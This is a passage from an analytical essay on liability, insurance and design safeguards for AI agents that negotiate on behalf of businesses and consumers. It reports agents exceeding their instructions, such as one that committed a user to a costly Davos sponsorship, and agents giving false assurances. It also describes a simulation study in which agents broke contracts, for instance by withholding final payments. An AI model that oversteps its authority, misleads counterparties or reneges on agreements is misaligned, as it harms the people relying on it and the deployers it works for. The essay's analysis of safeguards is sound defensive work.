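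The Singapore group found it hard to attribute any intention to a company whose agent departs from its instructions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a paper from Stanford, replies in effect that courts infer, impute and sometimes invent intent to decide who should answer for what, rather than to report what was in somebody's mind. On this view, courts could do the same for AI agents, using a list of factors, and attribute the conduct to the people or companies behind the software under existing doctrines. Like the Singapore group, Gervais and Nay see no need to make software a legal person.

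This would help a supplier prove fraud, which is hard when no human was dishonest. But it could also make the manufacturer that deployed the agent liable for deliberate deceit, which insurers do not normally cover, even if the manufacturer never knew the agent was bluffing.

### What insurance covers

The manufacturer's general liability policy would not cover a supplier's wasted tooling, though many businesses assume that such policies cover this kind of loss. They cover injury, property damage, and a short list of other wrongs such as defamation. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The clauses attracted a lot of attention, but they change little for the manufacturer because its general policy would not have covered this loss before.

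Professional indemnity insurance, known in the US as errors and omissions insurance, covers financial loss caused by careless work, but it is meant for services that a business provides to its clients. It might cover wrong advice that an agent gives to customers. A manufacturer buying parts is not providing its supplier with a service, so its claim on the policy could fail for that reason alone. Policies also tend to exclude dishonesty and liability that the business has taken on by contract, so a careless misstatement is easier to insure than a broken promise. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for these policies, which would rule out practically any claim involving the use of AI.

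Specialist insurers have begun to offer cover for losses caused by AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. It might pay, for example, if a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. AIUC, an American start-up, tests agents against its own standard before arranging cover for them.

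A policy that pays only if an agent's performance declines would not cover errors the agent was already making at the same rate when the insurer tested it. If the agent gave false assurances in 1% of negotiations then and still does a year later, its performance has not declined, and the tooling message could be part of that 1%.

Insurance is also poor value for small, frequent errors. A deployer whose agent reliably causes losses of 100,000 a year would pay a premium of more than 100,000, to cover the insurer's costs and profit as well. The deployer would do better to buy a filter. Insurance makes more sense for the rare assurance that costs a supplier 130,000. But insurers have reason to be wary even then, because a fault in one widely used model could mislead thousands of suppliers in the same week, whereas a purchasing manager's mistake affects only one company.

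An insurer that pays out normally takes over the deployer's rights against the developer, but only the rights the deployer had, so the 24,000 cap still applies. Insurers will therefore probably ask about the supply contract before setting a premium, and this may improve the terms developers offer more than individual customers can.

### When the deployer is a consumer

Sebastian Heyneman had none of this protection when his AI agent exceeded his instructions. As Yao recounts from a 2026 *New York Times* report, he had asked the agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

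Heyneman may have been going on business, but he was no better able than a private shopper to test the agent or renegotiate its terms. Yao would use the log to find the point where the agent left its task. Arranging access was part of that task. It is harder to tell whether Heyneman had accepted sponsorship as a way to get access, or whether the agent chose that route without ever showing it to him. For an agent that has departed entirely from its user's plan, Yao draws on the rule that an employer is not liable for an employee off on a frolic of their own, and looks to strict product liability.

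That is reasonable between user and developer, but it does less for the other party, who cannot see the log and may have spent money before anyone noticed the drift. If the user is excused and product liability does not cover financial loss, that party recovers nothing. Frankfurt Kurnit regards the question of when a consumer's agent binds the consumer as unsettled. It expects the answer to depend on the authority the consumer gave, what the other party could reasonably assume from how the consumer used the agent, and whether the software asked for confirmation.

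Some existing laws already treat private individuals more leniently than businesses. Australia's ban on misleading conduct applies only in trade or commerce, so it would not cover someone buying a family car. English courts would rarely find that a private buyer owes a dealer a duty of care for what they say while negotiating. German law, however, requires consumers as well as businesses to consider the other side's interests.

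Consumers can also have stronger rights against the developer than businesses do. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, and the seller cannot exclude this requirement by contract. A term making the user responsible for everything the agent does might be unfair and therefore not binding. But few people would go to court over a few hundred pounds.

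Suppose a buyer's agent writes to a car dealer, "He'll take it. Please hold it until Saturday." The dealer turns away another customer and loses 1,500 in profit. If the buyer wanted the car and then changed his mind, there is little reason to treat him differently from a buyer who asked for the hold himself and then changed his mind, which dealers put up with every week. If he told the agent to reserve every suitable car in town, he knew what he was doing and should pay.

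The rules ought to differ when the agent made the message up. The buyer could not have tested the software and probably has no insurance for this. The dealer did nothing wrong either. The developer sees thousands of these conversations, can correct the fault for all of them, and can spread the cost through its subscription price. The European Law Institute's model rules would sometimes excuse the consumer, which could leave the dealer with the loss. Making the developer pay the dealer directly would correct that, and it would fit the Singapore group's idea of limiting strict liability to products sold to consumers, provided the law covered financial loss. For now, a dealer's best protection is to ask for a deposit before taking the car off the market.

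## How can an agent be built to show what its deployer is committed to?

A deposit covers part of the car dealer's loss if the buyer disappears. It is also early evidence that the buyer is serious, because people who are only browsing seldom put money down. The buyer's agent can write "He'll take it" without putting any money down, so the message gives the dealer neither protection nor evidence.

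Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) defines the term as communication that is free, binds nobody, and need not be true because no one can enforce its truth. Cheap talk can still inform when both sides want much the same thing. For example, a buyer's agent has no reason to mislead a supplier about which gate is open for deliveries. Messages about commitment are different because a buyer wants the supplier to start early whether it will almost certainly sign or probably won't. Either kind of buyer has reason to write "the order is yours", so the supplier cannot tell from those words which kind it has.

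*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a version of this in a model of conflict. Every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate, so free messages carry no information, an outcome game theorists call babbling. Even a very small cost restores some information if it weighs more heavily on one type of sender than on another. A cost that is the same for everyone does not help. If every buyer pays a 500 registration fee and gains equally from an early start, the payment doesn't distinguish them.

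Reputation can make free messages credible too, since a regular customer that misleads a supplier will find its next message ignored.

### A fee that only a serious buyer would offer

Suppose a serious buyer closes 90% of the deals that reach this stage and a casual buyer closes 40%. An early start is worth 30,000 to either of them. If only one buyer in four is serious, the average chance of a contract is 52.5%. The supplier in the tooling example needs 54%, so it waits.

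Now let buyers offer to pay the supplier 90,000 if they break off.

| | Serious buyer | Casual buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking off | 10% | 60% |
| Average cost of the fee | 9,000 | 54,000 |
| Value of an early start | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Gain from offering the fee | 21,000 | −24,000 |

Only the serious buyer makes the offer, so a supplier that receives it can put the chance of a contract at 90%.

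Other fees would also separate the serious buyer from the casual one. If an early start is worth v and the chance of breaking off is q, a buyer gains by offering a fee F when qF is less than v, so F must be below v/q. That limit is 30,000 ÷ 0.1, or 300,000, for the serious buyer and 30,000 ÷ 0.6, or 50,000, for the casual buyer. Only the serious buyer would offer a fee between these limits. Both would offer a smaller fee, and neither would offer a larger one.

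A fee of 90,000 also equals what the supplier would lose on the tooling. With that loss covered, it is worthwhile for the supplier to start work even at a 27% chance of a contract, so it is safe if it has misjudged the buyer. With a fee of 60,000, the supplier would learn just as much about the buyer but would bear 30,000 of the tooling loss.

Legal liability can have the same effect if it is certain enough. The supplier's full reliance loss of 130,000 lies between 50,000 and 300,000, so a casual buyer that always had to pay it would not send the tooling message. But if suppliers recovered in only three cases in ten, the message would cost the casual buyer 23,400 on average, which is below 50,000, so the buyer would send it. A written fee is easier to collect than damages, especially if a third party already holds the buyer's money.

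The example depends on both buyers gaining the same amount from an early start. If the casual buyer gained 60,000, it would offer the 90,000 fee too, and the serious buyer would have to offer more than 100,000 to stand out. A serious buyer that is short of cash may be unable to risk that much, and an overconfident one will send a misleading signal in good faith, though it will pay for the mistake.

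A fee also changes the bargaining, because a supplier that receives 90,000 whenever talks fail can make unreasonable demands and collect when the buyer refuses. The buyer should therefore owe the fee only if it withdraws or goes back on settled terms. The buyer should also keep the fee close to the supplier's likely loss. English courts, for example, do not enforce a sum due on breach that is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. Lawyers can reduce the risk that a court will refuse to enforce the fee by drafting it as the price of a right to leave.

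### What the legal devices show

Lawyers have several other ways to mark how firmly a party stands behind its words.

| Device | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Subject to contract" | Neither side has a contract yet | How likely a contract is |
| Letter of intent | Which terms the parties have settled | Whether they must keep to them, unless the letter says so |
| Exclusivity until a set date | The buyer has promised not to deal with rivals | Whether it will buy from anyone |
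| Deposit | The buyer has put money at risk | Whether the sum covers the supplier's spending |
| Break-off fee | The buyer does not expect to pay it often | Whether it could pay |
| Offer to reimburse costs | The buyer takes on the risk of early work, up to a limit | Other orders the supplier refuses |

An offer to reimburse costs suits the tooling order best. The manufacturer's agent could write: "If you start tooling by Monday and we have not signed by 30 June, we will repay your tooling costs up to 90,000, less resale." In common-law countries, the supplier can accept that offer by starting work. It then has a small contract covering its costs while the parties are still negotiating the main one, so it no longer needs to rely on promissory estoppel to claim them.

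Choi and Triantis, two American contracts scholars, point out in *Designing and Enforcing Preliminary Agreements* that such a promise would be the simplest solution if parties wanted only to protect early spending. Many parties instead agree to negotiate in good faith, which is vaguer and harder to enforce. Choi and Triantis think these parties also want to discourage each other from trying to get a larger share of the profit, and to settle early who bears certain risks. For example, a lender and a borrower may fix how the interest rate will follow the market and leave the warranties for later. To keep its deployer from going back on such terms, an AI agent needs a list of them that ordinary software can compare with each new proposal.

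In at least one large market, buyers and sellers mostly manage without enforceable promises before the final contract. *Deal Momentum* (Hwang, 2018) draws on interviews with twelve lawyers who work on private company takeovers. The parties to these deals commonly draw up a short term sheet or letter of intent and mark its business terms as non-binding. They then act as though those terms were binding, and usually go on to sign a final contract on similar terms. Fear of lawsuits doesn't explain this, since only two of the twelve lawyers had heard of a threat to sue over such a letter. Most thought that a party that walked away would suffer little damage to its reputation.

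Hwang attributes the pattern to timing. Scholars had assumed that parties sign these letters at the outset, but the lawyers described signing them after the buyer had studied the most important information. By then the deal was already likely, so the letter reflects the deal's momentum rather than creating it. The letter also signals that a party is serious, because drafting it takes effort, and it gives the board and the banks a document to work from. The negotiators feel that they have given their word, and the law firms involved have reputations to protect. Hwang adds that parties to public deals usually avoid such letters because signing one could force them to disclose the talks, yet they still complete their deals.

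Twelve interviews cannot establish how often deals close after a letter, and takeovers differ from orders for metal parts. But if Hwang is right, AI agents could make letters of intent much less informative. An agent can draft one in seconds, before anyone has checked anything, and no manager will feel that they have given their word. A deployer can make the letters more informative again, at least in part, by letting its agent issue one only after steps such as testing samples, approving a budget and getting a named manager's signature.

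### Separating a question from a commitment

The chatbot at BMW Toronto wrote in the same friendly way whether it was asking for information or naming a price. A label on every message would help people and software tell the two apart. Engineers had this idea long before language models. FIPA, a standards body for software agents, defined separate message types for inviting, making and accepting proposals.

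Sorting a negotiating agent's messages into three types would do much to show what its deployer is committed to. An enquiry is a request for information and gives nobody a reason to spend money. A proposal sets out terms and the date on which it lapses. A commitment sets out what the deployer will do, or what it will pay if it doesn't. "You are our first choice, please keep the slot free" fits none of the three. This is an advantage, because the agent has to drop the request or turn it into a commitment to pay for the slot.

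*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) uses a rule of this kind in ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiate a catering contract. They can discuss anything for up to 50 rounds, but they have an agreement only when the customer accepts the supplier's latest formal contract. Even with this requirement, 159 of 162 negotiations ended in agreement.

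*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares two ways of recording what agents have agreed. In one, software turns the agreement into a structured contract. In the other, the software keeps the whole conversation, and a second AI model, acting as judge, rereads it at every turn to decide whether a proposed move falls under the agreement. The judge can handle terms that don't fit a set format, but the parties have to guess how it will interpret them, which is a problem for a supplier about to spend 120,000.

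The deployer may still break its commitment, however clear the label. In the second half of ContractSim, agents carried out contracts over eleven simulated weeks with partners programmed to comply as long as the agents did. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, and were told to maximise their own gains. They broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of episodes, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol did so most often as the customer, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. Breaches were no rarer when the contracts were easier to keep.

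These agents faced no court, penalty or loss of reputation, so the figures do not predict how real deployers would behave. They do show that a formal "yes" may be worth little when going back on it has no consequences. When the researchers told the agents not to break a contract first, or gave them incentives such as the prospect of repeated dealings, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that agents will need real institutional incentives to keep their contracts.

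### Paying to withdraw

One way to supply such an incentive is to charge a party for withdrawing. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes contracts that set a penalty for each side. Either party can withdraw, without giving a reason, by paying its penalty to the other. A penalty of zero creates no commitment, while one so high that no one would ever pay it makes the contract bind in the usual way. Penalties in between create intermediate levels of commitment.

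A contract could instead list the events that would excuse each side, but Sandholm and Lesser see three problems with such lists. The deployer may not foresee every relevant event. The number of combinations also grows quickly, and ten events that may or may not happen already produce 1,024 possible situations. Finally, if only one side can observe an event, that side may lie about it. A manufacturer that could cancel whenever demand fell would have a reason to report that demand had fallen. If the contract sets a penalty for withdrawal instead, no one has to check whether demand really fell.

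Sandholm and Lesser prove that these contracts can leave both sides better off on average than fully binding ones, and can make possible deals that neither side would accept if they were fully binding. The result holds even though each side has a reason to wait for the other to withdraw. Suppose a buyer finds another seller who is 20,000 cheaper, and the penalty for withdrawing is 15,000. If the buyer withdraws, it gains 5,000. If it waits and the first seller withdraws, it saves 20,000 and receives the 15,000 penalty, a gain of 35,000. Waiting is therefore better if the seller is more than about 14% likely to withdraw. When both sides reason this way, they can remain stuck in a deal that neither wants. Making them decide in a fixed order helps, because whoever decides last has no reason to wait.

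Like the break-off fee, the penalty can also signal how serious a buyer is. An option, where the buyer pays in advance for the right to buy later, reveals less because serious and casual buyers pay the same price, say 9,000. A 90,000 penalty costs the serious buyer 9,000 on average and the casual one 54,000.

Sandholm and Lesser mention that an agent could make low-commitment offers to several parties at once and then withdraw all but one. The buyer that told ten bracket suppliers to keep their June capacity free could do this honestly. But if the penalty were 5,000 per supplier, it would pay the nine it dropped 45,000 in total, while they would lose 360,000. The penalty has to reflect what the other side gives up. At 40,000 per supplier, the buyer would probably reserve capacity with only one or two.

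Penalties can also rise over time. Sandholm and Lesser suggest this mainly to stop agents from endlessly leaving and rejoining deals. It also suits early work, because the supplier's spending rises too. The manufacturer might owe 10,000 once the supplier has ordered steel, 50,000 when the moulds are half finished and 90,000 when they are complete. The manufacturer's agent could show a manager the current figure before the manager cancels the product.

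The model assumes that both sides know the odds of a better offer turning up, and it covers changes in what a deal is worth, not money that one side has already spent on it. Mitsubishi put such a scheme into practice in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan. But the penalties apply only after the parties have accepted them, so parties that want protection during the talks have to agree on a schedule of penalties at the start.

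### What a digital signature proves

A supplier that is offered a fee or a penalty also needs to know that the offer is real, because an agent that can invent a board approval can invent a break-off fee. Digital signatures address this problem, for example in the payment protocols that companies are developing for agents.

The best documented is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google announced in September 2025. It is built around the mandate, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes as a signed digital record that serves as auditable proof of a user's instructions. Suppose someone wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000 and will be asleep when they go on sale. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works like this:

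1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate containing the user's conditions.
2. The user approves the mandate on a trusted screen, which a language model must not control.
3. The agent finds tickets, and the seller sends a signed statement of the order.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate tied to that exact order.
5. Ordinary software on the seller's side checks the order against the user's conditions, and the seller returns a receipt.

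The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. After presenting an open mandate, the agent may not present another until it receives a rejection, so that it cannot use one permission for several purchases. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the seller signs the order to signal its own commitment to fulfil it and, if unsure what the user wants, can insist that the user come back and confirm.

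According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), the signatures guarantee that the mandate is unaltered, comes from the right source and has not expired. They do not show that the agent understood the user, because the protocol leaves the agent to work out what the user wants. AP2 supplies evidence for a dispute but leaves others to decide who pays when something goes wrong.

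AP2's mandates also come too late to help a misled supplier. They cover orders and payments, but the supplier in the tooling example loses its money before there is an order to sign. A signature on "the order is yours, start tooling" would prove that the message came from the manufacturer's system, but a court would still have to decide whether it was a promise. Developers could use signed mandates for this earlier stage too. A manager might sign one that lets the agent authorise up to 90,000 of early work by one named supplier until 30 June, and the supplier's software could check it before the supplier buys steel.

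Standards for this are still new. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced work on how agents prove their identity and pay, starting from AP2 and a Mastercard system called Verifiable Intent. Adoption is also voluntary. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for online shopping by agents, has an extension for mandates, but it operates only when both the business and the platform support it (UCP, *AP2 Mandates*), so for now a supplier can infer very little from a missing mandate.

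A deployer can also sign a statement of what its agent may do. It would name the deployer, list the agent's powers, give an expiry date and a human contact, and link to a page that shows whether the deployer has withdrawn it. Riedl and Desai want developers to train models to disclose their principal as part of being honest. A signed statement is more dependable than training because the supplier can check it. Unlike the agent's own claims, it also counts towards apparent authority. A line such as "may collect quotations only" protects the deployer.

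A statement of an agent's authority can reveal too much. If it says that the agent may pay up to 900,000, the supplier will ask for 900,000. The deployer could leave the limit out and, once the parties have settled on a price, confirm that the agent may agree to it. Agents using AP2 similarly disclose only the conditions that the other side needs to check. Authority is also no evidence that the deployer intends to go through with the deal. A buyer may give its agent full power to place an order and still go ahead only 40% of the time.

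### Design measures and the liability they affect

Fees and signatures are for the few messages the deployer means to stand behind. A well-designed agent must also avoid making accidental commitments.

The most effective measure is to enforce limits outside the model. The model drafts each message, and ordinary software blocks any that break the limits. Checking a price against a ceiling is easy. Recognising a request for the counterparty to start spending is harder, because a phrase like "you may want to get moving" contains no number or obvious keyword. The deployer can avoid this problem by allowing such requests only through a form with fixed fields, and by adding a line to every other message saying that it does not ask the reader to begin work. These controls help a deployer show that it took care, which matters in negligence and in the German claim for fault in negotiating. They help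 less against a claim based on apparent authority unless the counterparty can see the limits too.

False statements need a different control. Software can let an agent mention approvals, stock or budgets only when it can attach a record, and can copy the date and details directly from that record. If there is no record, the agent says it doesn't know. This reduces the risk of negligent misrepresentation and gives an Australian deployer evidence to support its agent's predictions. However, records can be out of date, and true statements can mislead. For example, "The board approved the budget on 3 March" could lead a supplier to start tooling even though the board has not yet chosen a supplier.

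A person should approve any message that tells the counterparty to spend money or turn away work. If 1% of such messages are wrong and each mistake costs a supplier 130,000, a check is worth 1,300 per message, far more than ten minutes of a manager's time costs. The agent should first ask the supplier what an early start would cost, so that the manager approves a figure. Approval reduces the chance of an unauthorised promise, but it strengthens the supplier's claim if the deployer later breaks its word, because the deployer can no longer blame the software. A deployer has to accept this if it wants suppliers to believe it. The system should also ask for approval rarely, because a manager who gets 200 requests a day will approve them without reading them.

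Confirmation steps have a further legal benefit in the United States. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, recommend letting customers review and correct a transaction before it becomes final, so that nobody is unexpectedly bound when an agent orders 100 mugs instead of one. They rely on section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets a customer undo a mistaken transaction if the software offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. Contract terms cannot override this rule. The section is narrower than their example, because it protects an individual who makes an error when dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. It therefore fits a shopper who types "100" into a shop's chatbot better than one whose own agent gets the number wrong. It does not protect companies or compensate anyone for wasted spending.

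None of these controls catches an assurance that was true when the agent gave it but later became false. To deal with these, the deployer needs a register of every assurance its agent has given, linked to the product or budget it depends on. When a manager cancels the product, the system identifies and notifies the affected suppliers. If the supplier spends its 120,000 evenly over 30 days, a six-day delay in notifying it wastes 24,000. A prompt notice prevents that loss. It also answers the complaint that the deployer kept quiet while the other side carried on, a complaint that has succeeded in Australia and France.

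The notice has to tell the supplier plainly what to do, for example "Stop work on the tooling today and do not buy anything further." Wording such as "Management is reviewing the product" leaves the supplier unsure whether to continue. The notice should also ask for an acknowledgement and go to a person as well as to the supplier's software. Expiry dates are a second safeguard, because an assurance that lapses on Friday needs no correction the following week. AP2 similarly recommends giving open mandates the shortest life that allows the agent to finish its task.

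A deployer may need logs to defend itself and to recover its money from the developer, though logs prevent nothing themselves. A useful log includes the instructions in force, the records the agent consulted, the drafts the software blocked, each human approval and the exact message sent. Tampering is easier to detect if both sides keep signed copies. Logs can also hurt the deployer, so some businesses may be tempted to keep fewer, but a missing log looks bad when the deployer has to prove it was careful.

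### Would anyone listen to an agent that always disclaims?

The easiest way for a deployer to protect itself is to put a notice on every message saying that nothing in it is binding and nobody should act on it. A sceptic could say that careful design has the same effect, because after enough filters, labels and approvals, the agent never says anything a supplier can use.

That is a fair criticism of an agent that can only disclaim. Its messages read the same whether its deployer is serious or casual, so suppliers will treat both alike. In the fee example, the serious buyer would give up a gain of 21,000 on every deal. Blanket notices also fail when they are most needed, because asking a supplier for work undermines the disclaimer in the same message.

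Most of what a negotiating agent does requires no commitment. It can ask for prices, compare specifications and explain what its deployer needs under a notice that nobody should act on these messages. Because these messages are plainly provisional, a rare message that comes with a fee, a signature and a manager's name stands out. An honest forecast of when the deployer will decide can fall between a provisional message and a commitment, since it helps a supplier plan even if it comes with a warning not to spend money because of it.

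The extra safeguards are clearly worth their cost for 120,000 of tooling, and a company that buys thousands of parts can spread the cost of building them. But nobody will negotiate a break-off fee for a 15-dollar keyboard. In that case, the agent only needed to ask Matt Robb whether he was at home before it arranged for a stranger to drive over.
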